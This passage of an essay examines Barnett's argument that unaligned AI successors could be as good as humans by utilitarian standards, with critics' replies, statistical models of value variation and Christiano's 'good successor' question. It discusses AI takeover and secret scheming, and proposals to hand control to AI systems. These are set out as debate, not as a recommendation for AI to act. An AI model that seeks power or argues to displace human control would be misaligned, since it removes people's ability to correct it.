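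Barnett added that AI systems might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. The critic replied that these systems might equally lack the intuitions that support it. A mind with neither kind of intuition isn't utilitarian, so the two possibilities don't cancel out. For example, an AI system that doesn't care about nature reserves still needs a reason to fill them with happy minds rather than solar panels.

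To show why fresh values are risky, the critic imagined a million possible values. Humans hold 1,000 of them in equal proportions, including those of one particular utilitarian. If AI systems share human values, that utilitarian's values get 1/1,000 of the weight. If an AI system's values are picked at random from the million, the utilitarian's values get 1/1,000,000 on average, a thousand times less.

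The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the selection is random and the target narrow. If there is a 50% chance that training reproduces the human mix, the expected weight is about 1/2,000, or half the human figure. Barnett's premise about training on human writing changes the assumption of random selection in this way. His claim that utilitarianism is a simple idea widens the target to a broad family of values. If that family includes 1,000 of the million values, a random selection gives it an average weight of 1/1,000, the same as humans give it if only one of their values belongs to it.

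But sharing a broad family of values might not be much use to any particular utilitarian. The critic interested in AI systems that seize power guessed that even two agents who both wanted to create good experiences could easily value each other's results only a hundredth as much as their own.

*Varieties of Doom*, a post about AI successors, prompted a similar dispute. One reader thought it didn't distinguish carefully enough between what any AI system would develop and what depends on accidents of how people build it. The post cited research as evidence that different systems come to represent the world in the same way, but this reader thought the research showed something more complicated. Even if systems did converge in this way, that would be evidence of shared concepts, not of shared aims.

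### Why a small minority could matter more than the average

The critic concerned with AI takeovers also thought Barnett was looking at the wrong quantity, because most people's selfishness matters little to a total utilitarian if nearly all well-being will come from the few agents who deliberately create it.

Suppose a unit of resources produces 1 unit of well-being when someone spends it on ordinary consumption, and 1,000 when someone uses it to create as much well-being as possible. These are possible results, with invented numbers:

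| Who is in control | Share of resources used to create well-being | Average well-being per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1% | 11 |
| AI systems with no utilitarian aims | 0% | 1 |
| The same AI systems, if they enjoy consumption twice as much | 0% | 2 |
| AI systems with a 5% chance of using half of everything this way | 50% or 0% | 26 |

The middle rows support the critic, since almost all of the human advantage comes from the 1%. But the last row supports Barnett's conclusion, because a utilitarian who cared only about the average outcome would prefer these AI systems even though they are less utilitarian than humans in 95% of cases. Humans use so little for utilitarian ends in this example that AI systems could exceed them by far more than they could fall short. So even if unaligned AI is probably less utilitarian than humans, its expected value isn't necessarily lower.

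Barnett disputed the assumption that self-interested spending produces so little well-being, because an AI system that gives itself an intensely happy life adds as much as one that creates an equally happy life for another system. The critic replied that selfish agents have little reason to create more agents, and that about ten billion humans would use the available resources very inefficiently. Barnett noted that this also counts against human control, since a small, rich human population could be worse by total utilitarian standards than a far larger population of poorer AI systems. The critic doubted that there would be so many AI systems, and expected those trained by current methods to want particular outcomes in the world rather than experiences for themselves, so they might have no selfish happiness to count.

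### Why billions of humans are one observation

Both sides reason from humans to other kinds of mind, but studying humans can't show how much kinds of mind differ. More than eight billion people are alive, but they share an evolutionary origin, similar brains and overlapping cultures. In the same way, measuring every oak in the world would teach someone a great deal about the height of oaks, but not how much height varies between species of tree.

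A two-level model separates these kinds of variation. Suppose every individual has a score from 0 to 100 for concern about total well-being:

score = m + u + e

Here m is the average across all kinds of mind, u is how far one kind is from that average, and e is how far an individual is from the average of their own kind. The standard deviation of u is τ (tau), and the standard deviation of e is σ (sigma).

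A survey of n people estimates the human average with a standard error of σ ÷ √n. If σ is 15, this is about 0.5 for 1,000 people and 0.0002 for eight billion. But neither survey provides any information about τ. With K kinds of mind, a researcher would estimate it from

τ² = (sum of squared differences between each kind's average and the overall average) ÷ (K − 1)

With one kind, this gives 0 ÷ 0.

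A forecast for AI systems depends heavily on τ. It also depends on the correlation r between the values of humans and AI systems, which could come from training on human writing. The difference between their averages has a standard deviation of

τ × √(2 × (1 − r))

If humans average 30 and nothing else is known about m, the human average is the best guess for AI systems too. With a bell curve, these are the ranges that should contain the AI average 95% of the time:

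| τ | r | Standard deviation of the difference | 95% range for AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 24 to 36 |
| 20 | 0 | 28.3 | 0 to 85 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 12 to 48 |

All three forecasts fit the human data equally well. Surveys provide the figure of 30, but the forecaster has to get τ and r elsewhere. Barnett's premise about training is in effect a claim that r is high. If he is right, AI systems are less likely to be either much less or much more utilitarian than humans.

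The model also shows that the share of utilitarians among humans can be low and still be unusually high compared with other kinds of minds. If humans and AI systems are two random draws from the same collection of minds, each is equally likely to be the more utilitarian before anyone measures them. Learning that only 1% of humans are utilitarians changes these odds only when combined with an assumption about how the share varies across kinds of minds. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally common, another kind of mind has a 99% chance of being more utilitarian than humans. If 90% of kinds contain no utilitarians at all, it has at least a 90% chance of being less utilitarian. The pyramid analogy works best if the shares are spread out, but the critic thinks that most kinds of minds unlike ours would contain no utilitarians.

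Choosing utilitarianism as the trait to compare favours the critic somewhat. People discuss it because some humans thought of it, and a trait chosen because one group has it will usually be rarer in other groups. For example, if each kind of mind had 100 values drawn at random from 1,000 possible ones, another kind of mind would share only ten of the 100 human values on average. The overlap would be larger if simple ideas recur in many kinds of mind, as Barnett thinks.

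More observations would help, but they are hard to find. The Mohists and Bentham reached related views independently, but they were all human, so this shows little about other kinds of mind. Developers have built many language models, but these learn from overlapping text. If K models have values that correlate at r with each other, they provide about as much information about the average as

K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)

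independent ones. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.8, this is 20 ÷ 16.2, or about 1.2. A million copies of a single model add nothing.

### Replacement by children and replacement by AI

Barnett also compared unaligned AI with the next human generation. Nobody knows exactly what values people born in 2100 will have, and utilitarianism had almost no cultural influence 500 years ago. Yet few people regard their grandchildren as a threat to morality. If unpredictable change in values is bad, he argued, ordinary generational change should be almost as worrying as AI.

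The critic who had asked about empathy would also object to future humans who found glory only in war and enslaved their enemies, but expected their own values to have more in common with those of future humans than with those of unaligned AI. This could hold even if values aren't innate, because some values may help almost any human society to function without helping a society of AI systems. For instance, every human depends on others in infancy, and most do again in old age, so lasting societies need people who care for those who can't repay them. AI systems that developers can copy fully trained and restore from a backup don't need this kind of care.

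| | Next human generation | AI systems trained on human writing |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Nearly the same genes, brains and emotions | None in common |
| Upbringing | Years among parents, teachers and other children | Training that a developer designs |
| Written culture | Each person reads a tiny part | Each system learns from a very large part |
| Institutions | People grow up under existing laws and customs | Systems start under human laws, but may not need the same ones |
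| Speed of replacement | About 2% of adults a year | A new version can replace every copy at once |

Written culture is the only row where AI systems might have more in common with past humans than children do, and Barnett's argument depends heavily on it. The other rows support the critic's view. *The Problem*, an essay on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, adds that people can quickly redesign even AI systems already in use, and that such systems could modify themselves far faster and more fundamentally than humans can. A test of an AI system's values could therefore become outdated much sooner than a survey of 30-year-olds' values.

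Children also vary independently, unlike copies of an AI system. If each of 1,000 children has an independent 4% chance of becoming a utilitarian, the number who do will almost certainly be between 20 and 60. If one AI system has a 4% chance of being utilitarian and its developer makes 1,000 copies, there is a 96% chance that none of the copies is utilitarian.

Barnett asked about other changes to the population, such as genetically engineered humans, human minds uploaded to computers, and conscious aliens who move to Earth. The critic was fairly relaxed about engineered and uploaded humans but thought the aliens would be more worrying than AI systems of human-level ability. The critic worried less about newcomers who had more in common with people today.

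That is a sensible way to judge how closely future values will resemble present ones. Barnett replies that values can resemble those of present humans without being good by utilitarian standards. Human descendants might inherit the demand for cheap meat along with concern for animals. Being human makes future generations more predictable, but a utilitarian has reason to prefer them only if enough of them inherit values that lead them to use resources for everyone's benefit.

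### Which AI systems would make good successors

In 2018, Christiano asked when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, a question he thought moral philosophers had neglected. He suggested that people who would welcome whatever their AI descendants chose to do were comparing AI to children, and that a corporation was just as accurate a comparison. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through space maximizing its equivalent of profit. Barnett replied that such a system could be conscious and get satisfaction from reaching its goals, as a person might from buying a luxury watch.

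Christiano thinks an AI system's preferences matter much more than its experiences. If conscious minds arise only as a by-product of the system pursuing its preferences, he expects little valuable experience to result, because nobody is aiming for it. The experience could even be bad, since pain may be the simplest way to guide a mind's behaviour, and an AI system indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of worker systems that feel it. So if AI systems will be conscious, an unaligned future matters more to a utilitarian, but is not necessarily good.

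Christiano imagined developers running a simulated Earth until evolution produced a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then giving that civilization control of the real world. Nobody would have trained its members to share human preferences, but they might still be decent successors. Many such simulations would also provide the independent kinds of mind that the two-level model needs, but results from evolved minds might not apply to trained ones.

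Even so, Christiano concluded that aligned AI was preferable, as *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* notes in its outline of the essay. He preferred it mainly because humans who stay in control can still hand over to a different kind of AI after more thought. Barnett objects that this option is valuable only if humans would use it well. Human attitudes matter here because people who mostly want more for themselves may never hand over control, even to a system that would do far more good.

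*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) shares Barnett's low opinion of human moral motivation but draws a different practical conclusion, that humans should give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. The post argues that human values will also change dramatically over long periods, so unfamiliar values aren't a special drawback of AI. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, guesses that a future nobody steers by moral values would be worth less than 10% of one that follows a compromise between reasonable moral views. If there are moral facts that determine what is best, the blogger guesses that the compromise future would itself be worth less than 10% of the best one.

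These percentages are guesses, and the proposal doesn't support Barnett's forecast about the systems companies would build by default. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only after strong evidence that the systems weren't secretly scheming, had coherent preferences, and had made good decisions when less was at stake. A developer who could meet these conditions would already have solved much of the alignment problem. Bentham's Bulldog also warns against AI systems that care only about profit.

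Some philosophers expect a superintelligent system to be better at moral reasoning because it is better at reasoning in general, and so to see that endlessly making paperclips is pointless. But many humans understand utilitarian arguments and aren't moved by them, and the same could be true of an AI system.

Conscious AI would create a further difficulty, even if it were aligned. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them while also avoiding threats from unaligned systems. A utilitarian would have to count any mistreatment involved in keeping AI aligned against the aligned future, and the harm could be very large if AI systems far outnumbered humans.
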